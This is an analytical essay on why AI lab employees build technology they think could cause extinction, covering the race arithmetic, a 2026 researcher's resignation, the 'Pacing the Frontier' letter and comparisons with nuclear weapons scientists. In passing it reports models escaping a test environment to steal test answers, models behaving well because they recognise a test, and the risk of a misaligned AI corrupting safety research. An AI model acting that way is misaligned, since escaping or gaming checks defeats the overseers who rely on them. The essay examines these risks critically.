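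OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. That July, Sutskever told Musk it could probably be done with less than $10 billion in hardware. In a later email quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk insisted that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". OpenAI released some of these messages to show that Musk had supported its fundraising, while Musk's case depended on showing that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Both sides therefore had reasons to be selective about what they disclosed, and emails in which the founders privately scoffed at the danger of AGI would have embarrassed them both.

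### Fear that is both sincere and useful

The emails count against the idea that the founders made up the danger for the public, but not against the better charge that the fear is real and the companies benefit from it anyway. A company that warns its product could end the world is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, and Samin claims that dozens of people do capabilities work there that they would refuse to do at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Warnings can also shape regulation to the companies' advantage, since a licensing system favors those that can afford the lawyers.

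In June 2015, Altman was planning a public letter on AI regulation. He told Musk he would rather wait until the new lab was under way, then release the letter with a message about the constraints the world needs. He may simply have thought that people would take it more seriously from someone who was building AI. Even so, he saw his lab and his call for regulation as helping each other.

One reply to the claim that fear sells AI is that more companies would use it if it did. Meta has as much reason as anyone to make its AI sound powerful, yet Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called the idea of an existential threat "complete B.S.", and its president of global affairs compared the discussion to a "moral panic". Altman's tone moved closer to theirs as OpenAI became richer. Amodei's essay suggests a reason. He thinks powerful people will be tempted to keep quiet about the risks because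 trillions of dollars are at stake. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes his description of AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very hard to impose any restraint on it.

The record on regulation doesn't fully support the charge either. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that require AI companies to be open about their safety practices, and that it wanted smaller companies exempted. A company trying to use regulation to hold back start-ups would want the laws to cover them. However, this is Amodei's own account, and Anthropic's serious competitors are all large, so the exemption would not help them.

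These replies are effective against the claim that warnings of doom help the AI business in general, but less effective against the claim that they help Anthropic. A company known for caution can benefit from warnings that would only hurt Meta. Altman's record is also awkward for his defenders, because he asked for licensing when OpenAI was well ahead and opposed approval requirements when they looked expensive. But critics who treat both his warnings and his reassurances as marketing have a theory that none of his statements could disprove.

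A lab's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company is also legally required to balance shareholders' interests against its mission, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says could lead some investors to discount the stock. These harms are predictions, but Anthropic has already lost business over its dispute with the Pentagon, after which President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Although this shows that the company will give up business for some principles, the dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons,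 so it doesn't show that the company's warnings about extinction are sincere.

Some of the angriest critics don't accuse the labs of faking their belief. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, and he thinks the people building them see themselves as something like prophets. On that view, the builders are sincere but mistaken, which would not reassure the people affected by their work.

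### Why a familiar number caused a panic

The argument and the numbers were already public before September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton had been giving odds of 10% to 20% for years. In 2023 the New York Times printed the 20% estimate that an Anthropic employee gave Kevin Roose over lunch, and it caused no comparable alarm in Congress. Then Coxon's resignation post and Hubinger's reply reached a very large audience. Coxon's post had 142 million views on X within a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he resigned from OpenAI with a similar warning in 2024.

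Researchers mostly judge an estimate like 10% against other researchers' estimates. It sounds moderate to someone who knows that the survey median is 5% and that some safety leaders say 70% or more. Axios points out that most other people hear it as they would hear the odds of a plane crash. Taken literally, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

The speaker's position also mattered. Hinton had left Google before he spoke, so people could hear him as a critic, but Hubinger was still employed to work on the problem. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

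The timing was probably just as important. Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's post reached people who already resented AI. Several polls showed public opinion turning against data centers in February and March 2026, and in a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey 77% of respondents were worried about higher electricity rates. Once the post began to spread, its popularity could have made it more convincing. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether the warning is true. It also doesn't show how many people were persuaded. The post had 100 million views, including those of people who thought it was nonsense, but Lichtenberg writes as though that many accounts had endorsed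 the warning.

Politicians still reacted quickly. Sixteen months after Altman warned Congress against requiring government approval, two researchers had frightened it more than any executive had. Senator Ted Cruz, who had been one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence.

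Some readers suspected that Hubinger's post was marketing for the share sale, but it seems more likely that he said in public what he was used to saying at work. If the post was marketing, it went badly. Axios described the labs as "in full panic" about public opinion, and Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's prospectus would list public hostility to AI as a key risk. This doesn't rule out a planned campaign, since campaigns can backfire.

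The labs now have trouble saying anything that doesn't sound suspicious. As Axios describes it, a typical manager uses AI for searches and emails, while an Anthropic employee spends all day with models that the public won't see for weeks. When the employee warns that AI may soon be powerful enough to destroy humanity, the manager has seen nothing that makes this plausible and may suspect hype. A manager who does believe the warning may ask why the employee is helping to build such AI, which is a harder question.

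## How employees justify building what they fear

The writer Jasmine Sun has asked researchers at the frontier labs why they build something that frightens them. For a personal project, she had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with them about how they thought AI would change the world. Some were friends, and others were acquaintances or strangers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she described what she had heard.

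She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone said they had no idea. Libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics all expected few jobs to be left for this teenager. The question was clever because they had to consider what would help a particular person, which they could avoid when giving an abstract p(doom).

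Sun writes in *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026) that she interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy people for an essay in the New York Times. The essay opens with the claim that most people she knows in AI "think the median person is screwed". The lab researchers mostly expected mass unemployment within a few years. But Sun told 80,000 Hours that a roughly 10% chance of AI killing everybody is also "not an uncommon belief" among them. She said that if she believed both things, she probably wouldn't build the technology.

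People speak more freely off the record, but nobody else can check what they said. Sun doesn't say how many researchers she met for the project, and the answers she repeats are mostly paraphrases of what she often heard. Her judgments about which views are common are informed impressions.

Many other employees may have nothing to justify. In a comment on Vojta Kovarik's forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, leogao, who works at OpenAI, guesses that the vast majority of people there don't regard extinction as a serious possibility, and that most may not really take AGI seriously either. For most people, leogao writes, a job is just a job. Some of the apparent conflict with Sun's account arises because she interviewed researchers, while leogao was describing a whole company.

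### The race argument

The race argument is that others will build dangerous AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it first. Sun heard it often, and leogao confirms that people at OpenAI justify their work by saying someone else would do it if they didn't. Sun calls the underlying assumption techno-determinism, the belief that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else decides.

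William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, defines racing in *Principles for the AGI Race* using two competitors, Alice and Bob. Alice is racing if she does something bad for other people to improve her chance of beating Bob, because she thinks the good of her winning outweighs the harm. She can reason this way even if she assumes that nothing she does affects Bob.

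Suppose a single company is building superintelligence, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A more careful lab is thinking of entering. It would have a 30% chance of finishing first, and would carry a 10% risk if it did. If the rival carries on exactly as before, the total risk is:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 3% + 14% = 17%

The careful lab has reduced the risk by three percentage points, and its employees can feel good about their work. But a company that suddenly has a competitor may test less and release sooner. If the added competition raises the rival's risk to 25%, the total becomes:

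0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 25% = 3% + 17.5% = 20.5%

Now the world would have been slightly safer without the careful lab. The two cases break even when 3% + 0.7*r* = 20%, where *r* is the rival's risk, so *r* is about 24.3%. The careful lab therefore has to be confident that its arrival raises the rival's risk by less than 4.3 percentage points. Nobody can estimate these risks that precisely. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, changing the question's wording moved the median estimate by five percentage points.

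| What happens when the careful lab enters | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The rival doesn't change | 17% |
| The rival hurries, and its risk rises to 25% | 20.5% |
| Both hurry, and their risks rise to 25% and 15% | 22% |
| The rival copies the careful lab, and its risk falls to 15% | 13.5% |

Dario Amodei defends Anthropic mostly with the argument in the last row. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible and to make other companies match them. He denies that this "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.

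This is a believable way for one lab to improve another, though only Amodei's word supports it. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." In the arithmetic, if the careful lab's chance of finishing first were 60% instead of 30%, the rival's risk could rise to 35% before entry did more harm than good. A lab that accepts the race argument therefore has a reason to try to lead, even though doing so makes everyone hurry.

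Some evidence suggests that rivals do respond to a lab's advances. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, which Amodei had pushed OpenAI to make as large as possible. After ChatGPT came out, Google's panicked leaders merged their AI groups. OpenAI's rivals might have built similar models anyway, but they did change some of what they were doing.

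The argument also requires people to know which lab is the careful one. Suppose two labs each carry a 20% risk, but each lab's employees believe theirs carries only 10%. Both groups do the calculation above and conclude that they should stay because it makes the world safer. If competition then raises each lab's risk to 25%, the total risk is 25% whichever lab wins, compared with 20% if only one lab had existed.

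OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google with AGI, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic because they didn't trust OpenAI. Another commenter on Kovarik's post thinks it makes sense to keep a company in the race if it really will use its power well, but worries that people at so many different companies believe theirs will. This mistake is easy to make because employees see their colleagues' good intentions every day and know their rivals largely through bad news.

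Amodei applies the argument to countries, rejecting a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, draws a different conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a US slowdown alone wouldn't provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if that failed. Amodei's position is much easier to defend if a year or two is enough to make superintelligence safe.

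Saunders accepts that a race can be justified, but wants the people in it to write down what would make them stop, check that the race is really close, and seriously try alternatives such as diplomacy. He has in mind the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb. Saunders saw no serious effort to do these things at OpenAI, with two exceptions. One was an unsuccessful alternative to racing, and the other was a clause about helping a rival project, which he thought mostly unrealistic.

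Rules set in advance are useful because the lab deciding whether to stop also profits from continuing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

### The size of the benefits

Sun thinks lab researchers most often justify their work by saying that AI will make the world better than it has ever been. They talk about cures for every disease, very cheap goods, and freedom from work that people dislike. The hope is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and who himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves authoritarian powers to build it.

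If he is right about the cures, delay would mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, so that each year of delay meant 60 million more deaths. There are about eight billion people, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A year's delay would then save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk by more than 0.75 points. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points. Counting future generations would lower it further.

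Great benefits are therefore a good reason to build AI eventually, but a much weaker reason to build it this year instead of next. Amodei now partly agrees. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about alignment from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Most of the people who would bear the risk also never agreed to it. Saunders argues that anyone who exposes others to serious danger needs overwhelming evidence of a net benefit (benefits ten times the harms might be enough), and that people without a stake should review the case. Amodei has not yet met that standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The public may not even want the future that some people in AI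 hope for. Sun's friends in AI look forward to infinite leisure on a government income, but she says that most Americans want to work and many don't want to live forever.

The benefits are also hard to use as a justification alongside the race argument. If someone will build superintelligence regardless, the cures will come whether or not a particular researcher takes the job. At most, that researcher can claim to have helped them arrive sooner or under more responsible control.

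### Influence from within

Some of the people Sun describes think they can at least make the technology safer by being involved. 80,000 Hours advises people to get involved for the same reason. The activist Remmelt Ellen objected to this advice in a forum post, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, and an 80,000 Hours staff member replied that a job at a lab, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some readers.

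A commenter on the same post argued that if worried people stay away, the labs will hire people who worry less. The commenter added that beliefs within an organization tend to converge, so a few persuasive people can change what their colleagues think. The commenter even thought capabilities jobs might be the best ones to take, because managers can easily dismiss concerns from the safety team, whose job is to worry, but not from an engineer.

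Ellen thinks the company changes the employee instead. Labs can use safety research to make their products more useful and improve their reputations, and managers can move people onto work they never signed up for. Ellen also thinks that working long hours among people on similar pay makes it hard to keep perspective.

Saunders's experience supports both sides. While OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for judging dangerous models, he noticed that it didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew could endanger humanity. A senior executive wondered aloud whether the company might sometimes want to. Saunders and several others argued for a promise not to release such a model unless OpenAI could lower the risk, and the company made that promise. Few people who use this justification can point to a result as specific. But the chief executive kept the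 final say, and Saunders writes that many or all of those who spoke up have since left.

According to leogao, alignment work at OpenAI gets a huge boost if its supporters can argue that it will improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. As a result, people tend to work on aligning the latest model rather than a future AGI. Sun says that an executive who doesn't care about safety may pretend to, because the best researchers care about it. Safety-minded researchers evidently have bargaining power, but it may get them only expressions of concern.

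### Letting AI solve alignment

Some people hope that AI will do the research needed to make AI safe. Developers would first build a system about as good as a human researcher and check its work closely. They would then run many copies of it to work out how to align a more capable successor, which could help align the next one. OpenAI's Superalignment team, on which Saunders worked, was preparing for systems smarter than the people supervising them.

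This idea is very attractive to people who work on capabilities because it makes their work a condition of safety, since the helper has to be built before it can help. Amodei makes a milder version of the argument when he says that studying alignment on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also expects well-aligned AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly.

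One problem is that an AI helping with safety research has to be trustworthy before anyone knows how to make it trustworthy. Anthropic has warned investors that a misaligned model could corrupt its safety research. Checking the AI's work would help, and researchers can rerun its experiments, but they can't safely test an argument that a much smarter system will stay honest once it has real power.

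The other problem is that a model that can do alignment research can probably also do capabilities research. If it speeds up both equally, safety never catches up, so the lab would have to pause capabilities research for a while and use the model for safety research. The forum post *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* asks whether a company can accelerate now and pause later without a plan for stopping that its employees understand and support. Lab researchers and middle managers agreed that this was difficult but seemed to feel less urgency than the poster.

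Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". He doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with that help. He objects to counting on AI before anyone has shown how much of the problem it can solve, which leaves open that it could be useful.

### Money and a place in the future

People in San Francisco joke about the "permanent underclass", those who will own no part of AI when human labor stops being worth much. Sun says most of them don't literally believe in it, but she has talked to many young workers who sought a job at a lab because they were afraid of ending up in that underclass. Her friend, a computer science PhD student at Berkeley, said about half of her cohort had decided to finish early to get jobs at AI labs.

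Here, fear of what AI will do to other people's jobs is a reason to build it, though fear is usually assumed to keep people away. Joining a lab may be prudent for any one person, but each talented recruit helps bring about the future they wanted protection from. As Sun told 80,000 Hours, most people can't escape the underclass "by getting a job at OpenAI."

Company shares could also protect an employee from poverty in a world that AI has transformed, but they would be worthless if everyone were dead. Even an employee who sincerely fears extinction therefore has a financial reason to concentrate on the futures in which humanity survives.

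Money probably explains why people join better than why they stay. leogao thinks many senior people at OpenAI no longer work for money, but because they like writing code, want to achieve something great in machine learning, or enjoy being part of something important. leogao guesses that very capable people who care mainly about money leave after a few years to retire or start a company. These are one insider's impressions of people who are already rich, but they seem plausible.

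### The view that AI should succeed humanity

A few people don't think human control is worth preserving. At a conference workshop, one man told Sun that everyone else was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, but he was more worried about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant humans. Another influential figure told her on a walk that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

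Sun calls these views "successionist-lite" and says they are much rarer than the others. She doesn't identify the two men or say whether either works at a lab. Qureshi suspected such people were posing or being ironic. Sun acknowledges that Silicon Valley has a lot of edgy humor, but she takes the views seriously because the people who hold them are influential.

The most serious version of the view is that intelligence or experience is what matters, whatever kind of being has it. A civilization of AIs with richer lives than ours could then be a worthy successor. This is like parents hoping their children will surpass them, except that parents don't expect their children to kill them. Greater intelligence also doesn't guarantee a richer life, or any inner life. A misaligned AI might kill everyone and then fill the world with something that nobody, human or machine, would enjoy, so even someone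 who would welcome a good successor needs alignment to get one.

### How worried employees can make a reckless company

A company might gamble with humanity's survival even if every one of its employees would refuse to. Kovarik imagines a company with two options. The first has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. With the second, the company is certain to lose 20% of its market share. For a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, since both leave it worth nothing. If its value is proportional to its market share, it should choose the first option, which reduces that value by 10% on average, over the second, which reduces it by 20%.

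The employees would presumably object, but Kovarik describes several ways a company could overcome their objections without anyone planning it. One is hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and applicants' estimates are spread evenly from 2% to 18%. If only those who put it below 8% are willing to take the job, the average estimate among employees will be 5%, half the true risk, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

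Another reason employees comply is that dissenters can't easily act together. An employee who refuses to do something may expect to lose the job to someone who will do it, so that refusing changes nothing. If everyone reasons like this, everyone complies with something they all oppose. Kovarik notes that refusing does hurt the company, because it causes delay and the replacement is usually less skilled. At an AI lab the harm could be large. Companies have offered researchers packages of around $100 million because so few people can do the work, which weakens any claim by those researchers that anyone could replace them.

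Kovarik also suggests that a company could divide information so that no team sees enough to recognize the danger. He offers these mechanisms only to show that this could happen, and acknowledges that the overall effect inside real labs might favor responsible behavior.

Leogao, an OpenAI insider, calls selective hiring "very real". Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. Leogao gives less weight to explanations that sound more sinister. Secrecy between teams probably explains little so far. OpenAI rarely fires anyone for caring about extinction, and the one case that people cite was complicated. More often, worried employees feel sidelined and leave. The company promotes people whose work is obviously useful to it, as most companies do. It has also roughly doubled in size every year, so newcomers bring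 their old employers' cultures with them.

If this is right, a lab as a whole could become steadily less worried even if no individual employee did. Interviews with sincere, thoughtful staff would also reveal little about what their company will do.

### What Gusterson found among weapons scientists

Physicists have also built things that could end civilization, and the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson lived among some of them. As an antinuclear activist in the 1980s, he debated a weapons designer at a high school and was shocked to find that he liked the man. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, home of one of America's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, to do what he called "deep hanging out" (Dreifus 2002, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*). He shared houses with lab employees and ate in the cafeteria. He told Guernica that he also went to a different church each Sunday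 and joined the lab's basketball team. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) came from this fieldwork.

Gusterson had expected the weapons scientists to be conservatives who feared communism, but many were liberals, and some had marched against the Vietnam War. One scientist told him that working on conventional weapons would be immoral because armies use them. He felt much better about nuclear weapons because he was sure nobody would ever use them. By this reasoning, someone who trusted deterrence could oppose napalm and still design hydrogen bombs with a clear conscience.

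Working at the weapons lab helped designers trust the bomb. Gusterson writes that the lab "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements", in a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces. Nuclear tests were especially important. A designer might prepare for 18 months for an explosion that lasted a tiny fraction of a second. If its strength matched his prediction, he had shown himself that he controlled the bomb. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of Gusterson's book, explains that this feeling of mastery extended to the politics of nuclear weapons. But proving that the physics was right couldn't prove that governments would never use the bomb.

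The weapons scientists' language also made their work easier. They spoke of testing a "device", never a bomb, and described victims as "carbonized" rather than burned to death. They often described their designs in terms of childbirth. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called their certainty that nobody would use the weapons a form of denial. Gusterson was less inclined to judge, which the reviewer considered the book's most serious shortcoming. Gusterson told Dreifus that he had absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb and no longer had nightmares about nuclear war.

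Parts of this are easy to recognize in the AI labs. Weapons designers worked up to 80 hours a week on problems that fascinated them, with excellent equipment. They believed that nobody could reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, although South Africa had dismantled its bombs and Brazil and Argentina had stopped before building any. Gusterson also often encountered the assumption that only Americans could be trusted with nuclear weapons, which is close to each AI lab's belief that it is the careful one. He quotes a rival explanation, similar to leogao's, from Donald King, an administrator who quit the lab and joined the antinuclear movement. King thought that most employees had simply needed a job with good pay and had never thought much about the morality of the work.

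Scholars often compare AI with nuclear weapons to learn how to govern it, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 academic works that do so. But the comparison fails in an important way as a guide to what employees feel. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that the scientists did not fear the weapons they created, and Gusterson set out to explain how people come to feel at ease with something terrifying. Some people at the AI labs are not at ease, say so, and build it anyway. If Jared Kaplan is right that many newcomers at Anthropic became worried after they arrived, then working there made people afraid.

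AI lab employees are also in a different moral position from Livermore's weapons scientists, who could tell themselves that their work succeeded if nobody ever used it. An AI lab wants as many people as possible to use its product, so its staff can't take comfort in deterrence. AI models, unlike bombs, can also recognize a test and behave well because of it, so good results give safety researchers less reason to feel in control than they gave weapons scientists. Leaving was harder at Livermore too, because secrecy could prevent scientists from showing a new employer their work. AI researchers who quit have plenty of well-paid alternatives, so staying is more of a choice.

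Gusterson interviewed three scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. One found the blast "impressive" and remained enthusiastic. Another was stunned and had misgivings about his work from then on. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and he eventually stopped working on nuclear weapons. No AI researcher has had an experience like that. Even those who put the risk at 20% fear something nobody has seen, which may make it easier for them to keep working.

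## Employees who resign, sign letters or speak in public

Some employees decide they can't justify the work. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

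Coxon wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

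He said he had spent only four months of his three years in the industry at Anthropic, and paddo notes that some critics say it was six weeks. His description of OpenAI therefore rests on much longer experience, and it fits leogao's guess that most people there don't regard extinction as a serious possibility.

### The colleagues who agreed

Several Anthropic researchers backed Coxon in public while keeping their jobs. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic "is trying its best" but isn't clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on overseeing AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

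Although they were agreeing with one another, the first three made different claims.

| Who | Whose belief | Feared outcome | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "The people building AI" | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | "We", plus his own estimate | AI kills all humans | Within the next ten years | Above 10% |
| Marks | "AI developers" | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Possibly in the next few years | None given |

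Coxon and Marks say people believe this *could* happen, but someone who puts the risk at 1% could believe that too. Hubinger gives a number, but for a period more than twice as long as Coxon's. A colleague who agreed with Hubinger might still think nearly all of the danger comes after 2030.

Marks's remark about seniority is the most informative claim in the exchange because it describes a pattern across a company rather than one person's opinion, though he gave no figures. If he is right, one explanation is that senior people see the strongest models first and hear how the safety work is going. Another is that they joined earlier, when few people would have taken such a job unless they already believed in superintelligence. Anthropic's founders, for example, were worried before they founded the company. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people who joined in the same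 year but now hold different ranks.

Nolan reports that Marks, posting in a personal capacity, also said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This is the race argument again, and Marks also thinks researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

### How the company replied

Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic then gave CBS a statement about its safeguards, which paddo calls boilerplate. Dario Amodei went much further, telling CNN on September 13, as paddo quotes him, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said, "We need to slow down."

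Coxon and Amodei still wanted different things. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, Coxon had written that preventing a race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In his essay on pacing, published the day before the CNN interview, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Coxon also thought that no private company should begin the final stretch toward superintelligence, whereas Amodei proposed that Anthropic set its own pace and let outside evaluators watch. paddo concludes that the two men were arguing only about who should be in control, not about the danger.

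That conclusion seems right, and it limits what a resignation can show about belief. People who leave are not necessarily more afraid than those who stay. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% and stays, while Coxon, who left, gave no number. Coxon closed by questioning other researchers' reasons for staying, asking them whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

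### What the critics said

The most common complaint was that Coxon offered no evidence. In a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public.

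Coxon partly conceded this. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He apparently thinks that racing is itself irresponsible, which would reconcile what he told Axios with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly.

The lack of evidence means that an investigator looking for negligence would learn very little from Coxon. It matters less for his main factual claim, which was about what his colleagues believe. A colleague's testimony is relevant evidence for that, particularly when others who still work there confirm it under their own names. Forlini's further complaint, that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do, is somewhat unfair, since he had suggested a temporary ban.

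Other critics disputed the scale of the danger. Coxon had written that "no other human activity poses this level of danger," and Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* pointed to a war involving the largest nuclear arsenal and to continuing greenhouse gas emissions. Coxon's comparison is defensible if Hubinger's estimate is about right, but not if the true figure is one in a million. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought that recorded incidents of AI systems breaking into real companies called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

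Some skeptics suspected a campaign. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's first post, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive that quoted him, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo thinks this was an ordinary press embargo, in which a source talks to a newspaper in advance on condition that it holds the story until an agreed time. Planning shows that Coxon wanted attention, which he did little to hide, but it doesn't explain why Hubinger and Marks would agree with him.

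Coxon's financial interests are a better test of the marketing theory. Anthropic's employees can't keep any of their shares until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but saying publicly that its staff took the stakes less seriously than Anthropic's would have been an odd way to raise their value.

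### "Pacing the Frontier"

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed the public statement "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. It appeared on July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to their test.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement's signatories make one request. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." In automated AI development, AI systems design and train their successors. The signatories turned to government because they think a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful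 rivals. One of them, Stephanie Chan of Google, also mentions antitrust law, which can make agreements between competitors risky.

The text does not state that its signatories expect human extinction, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause either. The signatories want a way to slow automated research to be developed, but leave open whether anyone should use it. A signature therefore doesn't show that someone expects extinction, and an employee who puts the risk at 50% could refuse to sign because they find the request too weak.

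Signing the letter was also fairly safe, since nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI had to defy the boss to do it. Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are near the top of the list of signatories. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes OpenAI's response, which said that the world may at some point need to pace AI's progress.

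*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first evening, July 28, and a copy from that evening shows where they worked. The number passed 1,200 the next day, and Simon Willison, a software developer, later reported 1,324 on his blog.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

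These are shares of the list, not of each company's staff, and the site gives no headcounts. Almost certainly, only a minority of employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had signed by that evening. The signatories could be a majority at Anthropic only if it had at most 1,066 employees, and at OpenAI only if it had at most 660, a number it had already passed by the end of 2023. If Anthropic had 4,000 employees, about 13% of them signed, and if it had 6,000, about 9% did. At Google, which employs well over 100,000 people, the share was below 0.2%, but most of its employees have nothing to do with training AI models, so little can be inferred from that figure about Google DeepMind.

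Researchers could have signed at a much higher rate than staff overall, but the list also includes recruiters, account executives and an associate general counsel. Many capabilities staff signed too, including Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, and several people who give pretraining as their job at OpenAI.

A signature is weak evidence of how afraid someone is. The signatories include Ben Mann, the Anthropic founder who told Kevin Roose in 2023 that he was "not too concerned", and Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, who seemed fairly calm when Lewis-Kraus visited. They may have become more worried since then, but they didn't need to be more worried to sign.

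### What the signatories wrote

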